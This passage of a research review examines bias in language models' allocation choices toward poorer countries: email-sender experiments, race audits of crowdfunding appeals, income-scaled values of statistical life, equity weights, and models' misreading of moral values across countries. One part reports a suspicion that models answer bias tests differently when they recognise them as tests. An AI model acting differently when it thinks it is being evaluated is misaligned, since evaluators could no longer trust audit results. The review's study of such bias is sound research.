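| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% | 73.5% | 92.3% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 68.2% | 81.0% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 4.6% | 51.9% | 13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% | 2.3% | 20.4% | 11% |

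The three large models favoured the Southern sender, while the two small ones favoured the Northern sender. The order of the emails also affected the choices, especially Llama's. Llama nearly always chose the Northern sender when that person came first, but was about evenly split when the Southern sender came first. A habit of picking the first option cannot fully explain this, since it would have favoured the Southern sender just as strongly when that person came first.

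People seem to behave more like the small models. Ibrahim and colleagues, whose experiment inspired the study, emailed real authors and found that people with Nigerian or Pakistani names were less likely to receive a paywalled paper than people with German names. The small models also matter because they can run on a laptop or phone without a cloud service, so people may use them where internet connections are poor.

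### The income test

The list of Southern countries includes rich ones such as Qatar and Singapore. This let the researchers check whether the large models favoured the South as such or only poorer countries. For each model they fitted the equation

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × log₁₀(Southern income / Northern income) + order effect

where P is the probability of choosing the Southern sender and income is GDP per person. When the two countries have the same income, the logarithm is 0, so a alone gives the probability, averaged over the two orders. The last column of the table shows the results.

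At equal income, Claude had no clear preference, Gemini slightly favoured Southern countries and GPT-4o favoured Northern ones. The large models had therefore mostly been favouring poorer countries. In a related calculation, a tenfold increase in a Southern country's income cut its odds of selection by a factor of nine or ten. For example, a large model that chose senders from a poorer country 90 per cent of the time (odds of 9 to 1) would choose senders from a country ten times richer only about half the time. Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda won nearly all their comparisons. The small models favoured the North regardless of income.

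The equal-income figures are less certain than the overall pattern. The Southern country was richer in only 6.3 per cent of comparisons, so the estimates depend heavily on a few places such as Singapore and the Gulf states. When the Southern country was richer, the large models chose the Southern sender 38 to 44 per cent of the time, which supports the income explanation. GPT-4o's 35 per cent could still mean that a preference for poor countries was hiding a weaker preference for the North.

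Models that favour people in poorer countries may be estimating who would benefit more, rather than giving poor people's interests extra moral weight. A researcher in Ethiopia is more likely to lack a journal subscription than one in Germany, so the same paper may do more good there. The large models favoured senders from the Global South most strongly when the request was for a paywalled paper and least strongly when it was for a CV. When two tenured professors both wanted the CV, GPT-4o and Claude each split their choices about evenly. The models therefore seem to have been estimating benefit, but the comparison is imperfect because only the CV prompt stated what the senders wanted the document for.

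The small models may differ because of their size, because they probably had less feedback training, or because their developers may have used different training text. The study cannot separate these explanations. Testing several sizes of the same model, or one model before and after feedback training, would help.

Gemma chose Georgia in 53 per cent of comparisons, more than any other Southern country except Singapore. In 40 per cent of its explanations for choosing Georgia, it described the sender as near the university, although the prompt does not give the university's location. Gemma apparently treated the professor as American and confused the country with the American state. That would be a bias towards places near the typical writer of the training text. But the models wrote their explanations after giving their decisions, so the explanations may not be the real reasons.

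### A tie-breaker, not a full judgment

The prompts required the models to analyse both senders and avoid an arbitrary decision, which encouraged them to find a reason to choose one when the country was the only difference. The prompts had no option for calling the two requests equal. Claude still declined to choose in 3.3 per cent of cases, usually on the grounds that choosing by nationality would be discrimination.

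Forbidding ties can create a bias that is otherwise absent. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine models compare pairs of résumés that differed only in a section on interests and community activities. When the models had to pick one, they mostly picked the first, and the selection-rate ratio between minority and Anglo candidates was 0.39, which would normally look like severe discrimination. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so for at least 94 per cent of pairs, and the disparity disappeared.

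The large models probably use national income as a tie-breaker. Selection fell steadily as national income rose, and neither chance nor the order of the emails can easily explain that pattern. A neutral option might have removed much of the preference for poorer countries, as it did when models traded lives by nationality.

But national income is a crude guide to individual need. Someone following it would help a wealthy student from Kampala before a poor one from Athens. The senders are also all academics with email, unlike a herder whom surveys have missed. The study is good evidence against a general preference for rich countries in these three large models, but much weaker evidence about how they treat the poorest people within a country.

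### Transparent and disguised audits

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, written in the style of American crowdfunding pages. Each appeal includes a name that suggests the person's race and gender. The benchmark tests whether the form of an audit changes its result, but it does not test distance or global poverty.

When models rated appeals one at a time on a five-point scale, they gave minorities slightly higher scores, by 0.09 points for Black people and less for Hispanic and Asian people. When models ranked several appeals side by side, they placed Asian people 0.067 places lower than White people on average, or about one place in every 15 rankings. Hispanic people probably also ranked slightly lower, while Black people neither gained nor lost.

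Models also divided $10,000 among several people in two kinds of audit. In a transparent audit of race, the model receives four appeals that are identical except for the name. In a disguised audit, the four people also have different stories, so the comparison is no longer obvious. Over many prompts, each racial group appears equally often with each story and in each position, so any difference between the groups' average amounts must come from the names or from chance.

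In the transparent audits of race, the typical model always gave everyone $2,500. In the disguised audits, it split the money equally only 2 per cent of the time, and the average gap between White people and other groups rose from $36 to $121, about 5 per cent of an equal share.

These are averages of the size of each model's gap, whichever group it favoured, so they do not mean that minorities received $121 less. Chance also inflates these averages, because once a model stops splitting the money equally, its group averages will differ a little even if it ignores names. Some of the rise may be noise, and even the larger gap is small.

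Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal between rating and ranking in hiring, lending and medical triage. Across 40,726 requests to five newer models, they found no reliable difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons between racial or gender groups. In hiring, the rating advantage for Black candidates was about half the size of the one Lukk found and too small to be sure of. In hiring, but not in lending or triage, they could rule out a ranking penalty for Asian people as large as Lukk's. Being listed first raised a person's ranking by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any from race or gender.

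Lukk suspects that models split money equally in transparent audits because they recognise a test of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, which seems to favour a simpler explanation, that the models treated equal claims equally. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because the models called the hobby comparison a fairness test 89 per cent of the time when asked its purpose. They rarely volunteered that answer for disguised sets.

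Whichever explanation is right, an equal split between identical appeals says little about real ones, which always differ.

### Blame and benefit

The stated cause of someone's need affected how much money models gave far more than the person's name did. In one group of rent appeals, people cannot get to work because their car is out of action after an accident, a repair they put off, or a crash while driving drunk. Across all the appeals, Lukk found that models gave $469 more to people whose trouble had an outside cause than to people who had brought it on themselves by an ordinary mistake. Those who had made an ordinary mistake received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such as drinking. People who had started treatment or made some other amends received $795 more, or roughly $590 more without Grok 4.20, which gave a much larger increase for this than the other models did.

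In surveys in Western countries, people judge welfare claimants similarly. Models' allocations also depend on how the task is worded. In a smaller set of disguised prompts, people whose need had an outside cause typically received $165 more than those who had made a mistake. The gap rose to $280 when models were asked who would benefit most, and to $381 when they were asked who was most deserving.

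This pattern could help the very poor, whose troubles often come from drought, illness or war, but only if the model's input includes the cause. A herder applying in person can explain that the animals died in a drought, while a register may record only that the household has no animals.

In medicine, models were much less likely to act on blame. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning, on a choice between two patients who need a kidney. One has smoked, drunk heavily or taken drugs, but has since stopped. In an earlier study that used the same question, 67.6 per cent of people gave the kidney to the other patient. The models opted for random selection 82.6 per cent of the time. Like people, they judged the patient responsible for the habit, but they judged it much less fair to decide on that basis.

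These results may be compatible. In the kidney question, both patients have the same prospects after a transplant, so a model that disregards blame should not favor either. Lukk's appeals don't specify how much good the money will do, and a model may estimate that rent money does less for someone who is still drinking. The penalty could therefore come from a lower estimate of benefit rather than a lower moral weight, which would also fit the reward for starting treatment. But rent money seems about as useful after a neglected repair as after an accident, so blame may explain some of the difference.

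Models were also more forgiving than people towards patients who could not easily have known the risk. When a patient had known the danger, 37.4 per cent of models answering without reasoning gave the kidney to the other patient. That share fell to 12.6 per cent when neither the patient nor the community had easy access to information about the danger. People's answers changed much less. Hosseini and colleagues point out that this leniency extends to communities with poor access to health information, which include many of the very poor.

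### The same case twice

A model that allocates help should also give similar answers when given the same case again. Models were fairly consistent on the kidney questions. Over ten repetitions, the typical model gave its most common rating 63 to 84 per cent of the time, depending on the question. The preference for deciding at random also held in similar cases about lung cancer and hip replacement.

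Real records produced far less stable results. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires from people seeking help with homelessness in St. Louis. To keep the data confidential, the researchers ran two small models on their own machines. Each model compared pairs of households, and the researchers combined its choices into a ranking, then repeated the process. The table gives the correlation between each model's two rankings.

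| Group | Llama 3 8B, first run against second | DeepSeek 7B, first run against second |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The rankings also had almost nothing in common with the city's official vulnerability scores. Those scores have critics too, and they predicted caseworkers' decisions only for single adults, and not very well. But at least the same answers always give a household the same score.

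Unstable rankings do not necessarily discount anyone, since the errors could affect all households equally. But people with incomplete records may be more exposed to them. Among families and young people, unanswered questions were among the features that most influenced the rankings, moving some households up and others down. Larger models might do better with the same files.

Pokharel and colleagues asked several larger models to decide which of two households should get longer-term housing and which should get a place in an emergency shelter. They used ten simplified pairs of households that contained no confidential data. As a group, the models behaved much like lay volunteers in an earlier experiment. When shown only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, every model except GPT-3.5 tended to give the longer-term housing to the household at lower risk.

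This is nearly the reverse of the preference for poorer countries in *Need or Reputation?*. A sender's poverty suggests that a paper will be more useful, whereas a high risk of becoming homeless again can suggest that housing will fail. Models may be aiming for the best result in both cases. If so, the poorest people will gain when their need makes help look more effective and lose when it makes help look less effective.

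### Open comparisons and ordinary work

The two emails in *Need or Reputation?* differ only in the country, so the study is a transparent audit in Lukk's sense. It shows what models do when equity is visibly at issue, whereas in routine work the country would be one detail among many in a pile of proposals.

Hiring is where researchers have looked most closely at how such details change results. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added company names, descriptions of workplace culture and instructions such as accepting only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent between racial or gender groups. Simple instructions not to discriminate, which had worked in plainer tests, no longer worked. Editing the model's internal representation of race and gender reduced the gaps to below 2.5 per cent.

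Removing names from résumés is not enough to prevent bias either. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that 18 models could still infer ethnicity from languages and gender from hobbies in anonymised résumés from Singapore. Résumés that suggested Chinese or Caucasian men did better than those that suggested Malay or Indian women, and asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce this bias. Chen and Xiao found that models could often infer ethnicity even when résumés listed identical languages, but this hardly affected the résumés' scores, so recognising a group does not always lead to bias against it.

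Findings about particular models also soon go out of date. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models with paired résumés and found that racial bias had reversed direction between generations. Newer models have already replaced the ones studied in *Need or Reputation?* and may not show the same preference for poorer countries.

Lukk's disguised design would suit aid decisions well. A researcher could write eight grant proposals of varying quality and rotate the countries among them, so that each country appeared equally often with each proposal and in each position. Every proposal would state the income of the households it serves, so that the model would not have to infer need from the country's name. If the same proposals did better when they came from Ethiopia than from Portugal, the model would be favouring Ethiopia for some reason other than the stated incomes. If they did worse,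 the model would be discounting Ethiopian households, which an open comparison could easily miss.

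## When people's time and lives are priced by income

An aid agency might ask a model for a cost–benefit analysis instead of asking it to choose between applicants. This method puts a monetary value on every effect of a project, including the deaths it prevents and the hours it saves, so that analysts can compare the total with the project's cost. Governments have used it for decades, and models can learn it from textbooks and official guidance. The standard version puts a lower price on the time and lives of poor people, so a model can discount them by applying the method correctly.

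### The value of a statistical life

Extra years of life have no market price, so economists estimate people's willingness to pay, which is the most they would give up for a benefit, for a slightly smaller risk of dying. They ask people in surveys or infer the amount from behaviour, such as the extra pay that workers want for dangerous jobs. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives an example in *The Use of Average Damages*. If each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to cut their risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay $1 million for a measure that saves one life on average. The value of a statistical life (VSL) in that community is then $1 million, where "statistical" means that nobody knows in advance whose life will be saved.

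Most of these estimates come from rich countries. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, found only 26 studies from 172 low- and middle-income countries. Analysts usually fill the gap by scaling a rich country's figure by income:

VSL_poor = VSL_rich × (income_poor / income_rich)^elasticity

The elasticity is roughly the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 per cent. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, use the formula to produce estimates for the World Health Organization. They start from an American VSL of 13,429,139 international dollars (Int$, a unit that allows for differences in local prices) and an average American income of Int$85,980. In a country with an average income of Int$2,000, an elasticity of 1 gives

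13,429,139 × 2,000 / 85,980 = about Int$312,000

With an elasticity of 1, the American figure is 43 times the poor country's. With an elasticity of 1.5, the poor country's figure falls to about Int$48,000, and the American one is 282 times as high. Pega and colleagues use 1 in their main analysis but note that the right elasticity becomes less certain as incomes fall. Missing data matters here too, because researchers can use the formula to price the lives of people no one has surveyed.

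The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also recommends scaling the value of a statistical life (VSL) by income as the default. Its *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* puts the VSL at $19.2 million for Luxembourg and about $240,000 for Tanzania, a ratio of 80. As a check, it suggests an income elasticity of 0.5 for rich countries and 1.5 for poorer ones. This lowers Luxembourg's figure to $12.1 million and Tanzania's to $127,000, which raises the ratio to 95.

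Suppose a donor could prevent either 50 deaths in Tanzania or one in Luxembourg for the same cost. At the OECD's default values, the benefit is $12 million in Tanzania and $19.2 million in Luxembourg, so the Luxembourg project has the larger net benefit. In forced choices between lives, GPT-4o tended to favour people in poorer countries. Without contradicting itself, the same model could favour Tanzanians when asked whose lives to save and Luxembourgers when asked which project has the larger net benefit.

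### Who pays for the safety

Pricing by income makes more sense when the people who gain from a project also pay for it. At the American value of a statistical life (VSL), cutting one person's risk of death by one in 10,000 is worth about Int$1,343. That is two thirds of the income of someone who lives on Int$2,000 a year, who would probably rather spend the money on food. Scaled to that person's income, the figure is Int$31. A government that taxed poor villagers at the American rate to make their roads safer would leave them worse off by their own standards, so using the lower figure respects their interests.

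This argument fails when a donor pays, because the villagers then give up nothing. The philosopher John Broome argues in *Philosophy protects the climate* (2025) that what people will pay to reduce a risk depends on how much they value both their lives and money. Poor people pay less because they need the money for other things, not because their lives are worth less to them. The price is a reasonable guide to what a poor person would choose to buy, but a bad guide to whether that person or a rich one has more to gain.

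### An hour's wait in 193 countries

Models price people's time differently depending on their country. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had five models act as an assistant that makes all of a user's decisions. The prompt names the user's country but gives no income. The user has arrived for a prepaid appointment, has nothing else to do that day, and can get a partial refund by waiting 60 minutes in a room with snacks and a toilet. The researchers offered 49 refunds between $1 and $25, repeated each question five times, and calculated the amount at which the model switched from refusing to accepting. They ran this test for 193 countries with three wordings of the prompt.

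| Model | Africa | Asia | South America | Europe | Variation between countries explained by mean income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.1 | $16.1 | $16.8 | $20.7 | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.3 | $3.7 | $3.0 | $6.6 | 82% |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.1 | $2.7 | $1.6 | $6.3 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.6 | $5.5 | $6.5 | $8.8 | 39% |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.5 | $16.2 | $15.4 | $18.5 | 24% |
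| Average | $7.5 | $8.8 | $8.7 | $12.2 | |

All five models set the highest price for Europeans, and all but Mistral set the lowest for Africans. Europe's average was 12 per cent above Africa's for Mistral but nearly six times as high for GLM-5.2. The two Chinese models, DeepSeek and GLM, came close to pricing time by income. Transport economists also tie the value of time to income. Research that He and colleagues cite puts the value of an hour of travel at about a quarter of after-tax pay in Europe and about half in low- and middle-income countries. The models may have learned this convention.

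Putting a lower price on a user's time does not necessarily harm them. An assistant that accepts $3 on behalf of a Kenyan user but declines it for a German may be serving both well, because $3 buys more in Kenya and the average Kenyan needs it more. The harm comes when someone uses these prices to compare people. If a clinic's booking system has to delay one of two patients and picks the one whose time has the lower price, it will always delay the poorer patient.

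When the prompt does give an income, models seem to respond to it less than people do. In *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025), the value a model put on travellers' time rose with their income, but less steeply than in studies of real travellers. This would soften the discount on poor travellers' time if a planner used the model's values to decide whose journeys to speed up. But an assistant acting for a poor user could also turn down money that the user would gladly accept in exchange for waiting.

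The size of the gap between continents is uncertain. The researchers recorded any price below $1 as $1, so GLM-5.2's African average of $1.1 is practically at the floor, and the true figure could be much lower. The $25 ceiling also hides differences. With one wording, Mistral's price reached it in all 193 countries and Claude's in most of them. With another wording, GPT-5.4 Mini set nearly the same price everywhere. All the offers were in US dollars, so part of the gap reflects the cost of living. He and colleagues suggest repeating the test in local currencies.

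Africa also looks less disadvantaged relative to GDP, because the models undervalued time there less often than in Asia or South America. He and colleagues fitted a line relating each model's prices to GDP per person, adjusted for the local cost of living, and counted the countries where time was priced above the line. On average, 53 per cent of African countries were above it, about the same as in Europe (52 per cent), compared with 28 per cent in Asia and 24 per cent in South America. DeepSeek and GLM put every South American country below it.

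The prices for Africans could still be unfair. The line is fitted to the model's own answers, so it shows only whether a country's price is high or low compared with what that model usually sets at that level of GDP. A model that valued rich people's time far too highly would still have many countries on either side of its line. The count also leaves out how far each country is from the line. Claude's answers to the wording that produced so many $25 prices put 98 per cent of African countries above the line, which raises Africa's average.

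A user whose assistant runs on a cheap model could easily lose more from the choice of model than from their nationality. An earlier study by the same group, *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025), used the same scenario without naming a country. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted an hour's wait for €0.20, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet required €11.09, 55 times as much. Llama 3.3 70B accepted €0.96 when asked in English but would not reliably accept even €1,000 when asked in Chinese. Newer models have replaced all of these, and the researchers tried no low-resource language.

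### The row over the 1995 climate report

Economists argued publicly about pricing by income long before language models existed. *Global row over value of human life* (Fred Pearce, *New Scientist*, 1995) reported that a draft IPCC chapter on the social costs of climate change valued a life at up to $1.5 million in the richest countries and as little as $100,000 in poorer ones. At a meeting in Geneva in July 1995, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed the chapter's summary. India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, had already called the calculations "absurd and discriminatory".

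The economist David Pearce of University College London, who co-wrote the chapter, refused to revise it and called the dispute "scientific correctness versus political correctness". He told Times Higher Education that the chapter only reported that people value risks differently and that income affects those values. He thought that valuing everyone equally would lead countries to spend their entire national income on saving lives. He also argued that averaging the values would hardly change the study's conclusions, and that using the highest value everywhere had no scientific basis.

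Meyer and Cooper (1995) replied for the Global Commons Institute, a campaign group in London. In *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*, they argued that the economists should have measured how much compensation victims would accept, rather than how much they would pay to avoid the harm. Willingness to pay suits benefits that people might buy, they argued, but climate change is a harm that others impose on them. Someone who lives on $700 a year can't pay more than that to keep a neighbour from flooding their house, but they can refuse an offer of $10,000 to allow it. Meyer and Cooper valued every life at $1.5 million. They wrote that if a theory implies different values for different nationalities, that only shows that the theory does not apply.

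Some people would refuse any sum, and a single refusal makes the total under their measure infinite. They estimated climate damage in 2050 at between 12 and 130 per cent of world output, compared with the chapter's 1.5 to 2 per cent. Part of the difference comes from changes unrelated to the value of life, including stronger warming and kinds of damage that the chapter had left out.

An example shows why each side could say the arithmetic supported it. Suppose climate change kills ten people, one in a rich country and nine in poor ones.

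| Value of each life | Total damage | Poor countries' share |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million (rich), $100,000 (poor) | $2.4 million | 38% |
| The average, $240,000, for everyone | $2.4 million | 90% |
| $1.5 million for everyone | $15 million | 90% |

Averaging the value of a statistical life across countries leaves the total damage unchanged, as David Pearce said, so it gives no new reason to cut emissions. But it greatly changes who appears to suffer. Using the rich countries' value for everyone makes the damage more than six times as large, which could justify far deeper cuts. The final, government-approved version of the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* describes both effects and states that there is no consensus on how to value statistical lives.

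In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, Broome (2024) thinks that much of the dispute came from the word "value". He says the chapter used it to mean only a sum of money, while the governments took it to mean how much good it does to save someone. The chapter mentioned that analysts could use weights to make the values equal across countries when adding them up, but it did not insist on this. Economists often add that a VSL prices small risks, not lives. Broome rejects this defence because a risk of death is bad only to the extent that death is bad. Under the usual theory of choice under uncertainty, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth a hundredth of preventing a certain death, so putting a price on the risk also puts a price on the life.

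The dispute over pricing lives by income is unresolved. The IPCC's 2001 report recommended using one value of life for all countries, and in 2014 every member government approved a summary that favoured adjusting for what money is worth to different people. Yet in 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the harm from carbon emissions using values of life 35 times as high for Americans as for Bangladeshis. American agencies use the same value for rich and poor Americans, although the rich would pay more to avoid risk, so the agency ignored income differences within the United States but not between countries. A model trained on this literature has learned from both approaches and could follow either.

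### Converting dollars into wellbeing

The adjustment that the 2014 summary favoured uses equity weights, also called distributional weights, which multiply each person's gains and losses in money by how much a dollar matters to that person. They rest on diminishing marginal utility, the idea that each extra dollar adds less to someone's wellbeing the more they already have. A common assumption is that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income:

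u = ln(income), so one more dollar adds about 1 / income

A dollar then adds 1/700 of a unit for someone on $700 a year and 1/50,000 of a unit for someone on $50,000, so it is worth about 71 times as much to the poorer person (50,000 / 700). An extra $70 benefits the poorer person as much as an extra $5,000 benefits the richer one, because each raises income by 10 per cent.

In the example of the two grants, a unit of wellbeing was worth $2 to a herder and $5 to someone in town, so measuring in money favoured the town by $3,000 to $2,000. Multiplying the herders' dollars by 2.5 gives them $5,000 and restores the original ranking. This correction only puts both groups' gains in the same unit. Any extra concern for people who are badly off, such as Layard and Oparina found in their survey, would require a further adjustment.

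Equity weights do not always give lives equal value. The table applies logarithmic weights to the poor country from the earlier calculation, so each dollar there counts 43 times as much as a dollar in the United States.

| Elasticity of the VSL | Poor country's VSL | After weighting | American VSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Int$2.0 million | Int$88 million | Int$13.4 million |
| 1 | Int$312,000 | Int$13.4 million | Int$13.4 million |
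| 1.5 | Int$48,000 | Int$2.0 million | Int$13.4 million |

The values match only when the elasticity is 1, because the weights then cancel the effect of income. Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce, who all contributed to the disputed chapter, later worked out the general theory in *The Aggregation of Climate Change Damages* (1997). They found that a single value for everyone fits many reasonable views of welfare, but not all defensible ones. Equity weights usually raised their estimates of global damage, sometimes by a lot, though some versions lowered them.

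The OECD leaves equity weights out because experts disagree about their rationale and how to apply them. A practical objection is that logarithmic weights would lead an analyst to approve a project that takes $70 from someone earning $50,000 and delivers only $1 to someone earning $700, even though giving the poorer person the $70 directly would do far more good. Many economists would therefore choose projects by their unweighted value and help the poor through taxes and transfers. The IPCC's summary warned that separating the two is valid only if institutions exist, or can be created, to carry out the redistribution. Such institutions often exist within a country, but between countries the main substitute is aid, which is shrinking.

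### Whether models make the correction

No published study seems to test whether models apply equity weights without being told to. *Need or Reputation?* shows that the large models it tested can respond to need when two requests are otherwise identical, but those models were choosing between people, not adding up costs and benefits.

The nearest evidence is discouraging. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how people and models divide goods. In one problem, 32.6 per cent of people chose the division that left everyone equally well off, making it their most common answer. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. The models preferred efficient divisions, even when the researchers made the alternatives more unequal. These results do not show how the models would value a dollar given to a poor person. Preferring the largest total is compatible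 with equity weights if the total measures wellbeing, but it would leave them out if the total measures money.

Models that do apply the weights may also set them too low. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that models underestimated how strongly income is related to life satisfaction in less developed countries. But the study measured income by a person's place on a ten-step national scale, and moving up a step takes far fewer dollars in Ethiopia than in Germany. So even the models' underestimates imply that a dollar does more good in Ethiopia, though they understate the difference.

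A researcher could run a simple, direct test by asking a model to choose between two flood barriers that cost the same, one preventing $1 million of losses to households on $700 a year and the other preventing a larger sum for households on $50,000. Raising the larger sum until the model switched to the second barrier would show the relative weight it implicitly gives the poorer households' losses. A model that added up plain dollars would switch just above $1 million, while one that used logarithmic weights would switch at about $71 million. Asking for "the better project" in some prompts and "a cost–benefit analysis" in others would show whether the request itself causes the discount.

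Until someone runs such a test, an agency can avoid part of the problem by asking the model to report deaths and hours separately from money. Broome suggests using a year of healthy life as the common unit, since it is worth roughly the same to anyone. A smaller gap would remain, because people in poor countries tend to die younger. If a 30-year-old in a poor country could expect 35 more healthy years and one in a rich country could expect 45, saving the first would count for about a fifth less than saving the second, whereas pricing by income can make it count for a fortieth as much.

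## What models get wrong about absent people and their values

Measuring aid in healthy years of life avoids the discount on poor people's lives that comes from pricing lives by income, but an agency still has to weigh those years against cash, schooling and other uses of its budget. Suppose a model gives every villager full moral weight and must choose between saving one child's life and giving 75 families a year's cash support. If it assumes that the villagers value a child's life as much as support for 50 families, it will recommend the cash. If they actually value it as much as support for 100 families, that recommendation goes against their wishes, even though the model counted them all equally.

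The score uses the right moral weight but a wrong estimate of the benefit. Better facts about incomes or illness would not correct the error, because it is about what the villagers value. Donors can make the same mistake, as the charity evaluator GiveWell found when it paid for a survey.

### Asking people in Ghana and Kenya

GiveWell recommends charities by how much good they do per dollar, so it has to put numbers on trade-offs like this one. An early set came from a survey of its own staff. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) notes that very few researchers had asked people in low-income countries about such trade-offs. That year, GiveWell funded IDinsight, a research organisation, to survey about 2,000 people in Ghana and Kenya.

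Redfern, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*, report results for 1,820 low-income respondents, who consumed $329 a year on average. Interviewers first used pictures to explain probability and tested whether people had understood. They then asked how much each person would pay, in instalments over ten years, to slightly lower their own risk of dying, and how much to lower their child's. The answers imply a value of a statistical life (VSL) of Int$66,795 to Int$90,453.

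Most extrapolations from rich countries give a lower value of a statistical life (VSL) than the survey found, according to IDinsight's *Beneficiary Profiles* (2019). These estimates depend heavily on the assumed income elasticity. For someone on Int$1,000 a year, probably more than the survey's respondents had, the formula that Pega and colleagues use gives a VSL of only about Int$17,000 with an elasticity of 1.5 and about Int$156,000 with an elasticity of 1. The survey is therefore evidence against the steeper discount, but not against all adjustment for income.

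The same people also imagined deciding for their community between a programme that saves lives and one that hands out cash. They were not spending their own money, so their answers avoided Broome's objection that willingness to pay depends on what people can afford. The implied value of a life was similar, but the preference for saving young children was much stronger.

IDinsight's *Using people's preferences and values to inform funding decisions* reports that respondents put more emphasis than GiveWell had assumed on saving lives relative to cash, and on young children relative to older children and adults. GiveWell had not expected the survey to change many minds. In *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)*, GiveWell estimated a 35 per cent chance that at least four staff members would change one of their weights by a quarter or more because of the research.

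IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* states that GiveWell went on to value saving lives more highly, partly because of the survey. But GiveWell (2020) describes its 2020 weights as having a slightly higher value for young children and essentially no change in the value of averting a death relative to raising consumption. Both accounts could be true if GiveWell had already raised the value of saving lives in its 2019 model.

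The survey does not give a precise cash value for a life. In pilot studies, answers had depended heavily on how interviewers framed the question. When IDinsight repeated the exercise in Kenya in 2025, with new techniques to make answers more realistic, the results were broadly similar to those of 2019. About a quarter of respondents said that no number of cash recipients would persuade them to choose cash over saving one more child. Such a refusal sets no upper limit on the value of a life, so any average depends on how the analyst treats it. When the alternative to cash was access to family planning for a young woman, nearly everybody refused in the same way. Some may firmly believe that cash can't make up for these things, while others may reject the question.

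GiveWell did not want to discount the poor, and its staff knew a lot about them. A language model that compares a malaria programme with cash transfers will probably draw on what donors and evaluators have written, including assumptions that villagers would dispute.

### Estimating the morals of 48 countries

Language models also misjudge people's values more generally, and they make larger errors about people outside the West. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Aliah Zewail and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) compares models' estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The questionnaire covers six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. People rated statements about each value from 1 to 5, and the researchers adjusted the results to match each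 country's mix of ages and sexes.

They then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer, repeating every question ten times. This produced 103,680 estimates, as Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, explains. The researchers summarised the error for each country as a distance:

error = √( sum over the six values of (model's estimate − survey average)² )

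If a model's estimate is 0.8 points too low for purity, 0.6 too low for equality and correct for the other four values, the error is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1. The errors were largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

The researchers also checked whether the estimates were too high or too low. The models overestimated the overall moral concern of people in the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Their estimates of care and authority tended to be too high for Western countries. Their estimates of equality and purity were too low for most countries, especially less Westernised ones.

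Ignorance could explain part of this apparent favouritism towards the West. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (Howard, Su and Fraser, 2026) summarises an earlier survey of 25 populations, which found that people outside the West tend to endorse purity more strongly. If a model guessed nearly the same purity score for every country, its guesses would fall furthest short outside the West. That would be the same pull towards the average that thin data produces in other cases. It can't be the whole explanation, because a model that guessed the world average would be too high about as often as too low, and the purity estimates were too low in most countries.

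Either kind of error could lead to bad advice. If a model underestimates how much Nigerians care about equality, it might advise an agency to give cash to a village's ten poorest households and fail to mention that the neighbours may find this unfair. The agency would then face a quarrel that a few conversations could have prevented.

The survey has weaknesses. People answered online, so they were probably better connected and better educated than their compatriots, and the very poor are missing from the human data as well as from the training text. The review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* reports that the five values measured by the questionnaire's first version did not hold up as separate traits in a study of 27 countries, though the newer six-value version has done better. But Zewail and colleagues found the same pattern in data from 63 countries in 29 languages,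 using a different theory of morality that concerns forms of cooperation such as family duty, reciprocity and bravery.

### What changing the language does

Models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations even when asked in the local language. Zewail and colleagues surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, using translations into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and asked the models the same questions in those languages.

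Naming the country in the prompt helps more often. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) cites research by Tao and colleagues in which this made models' answers more like those of local people for 71 to 81 per cent of countries but didn't help for the rest.

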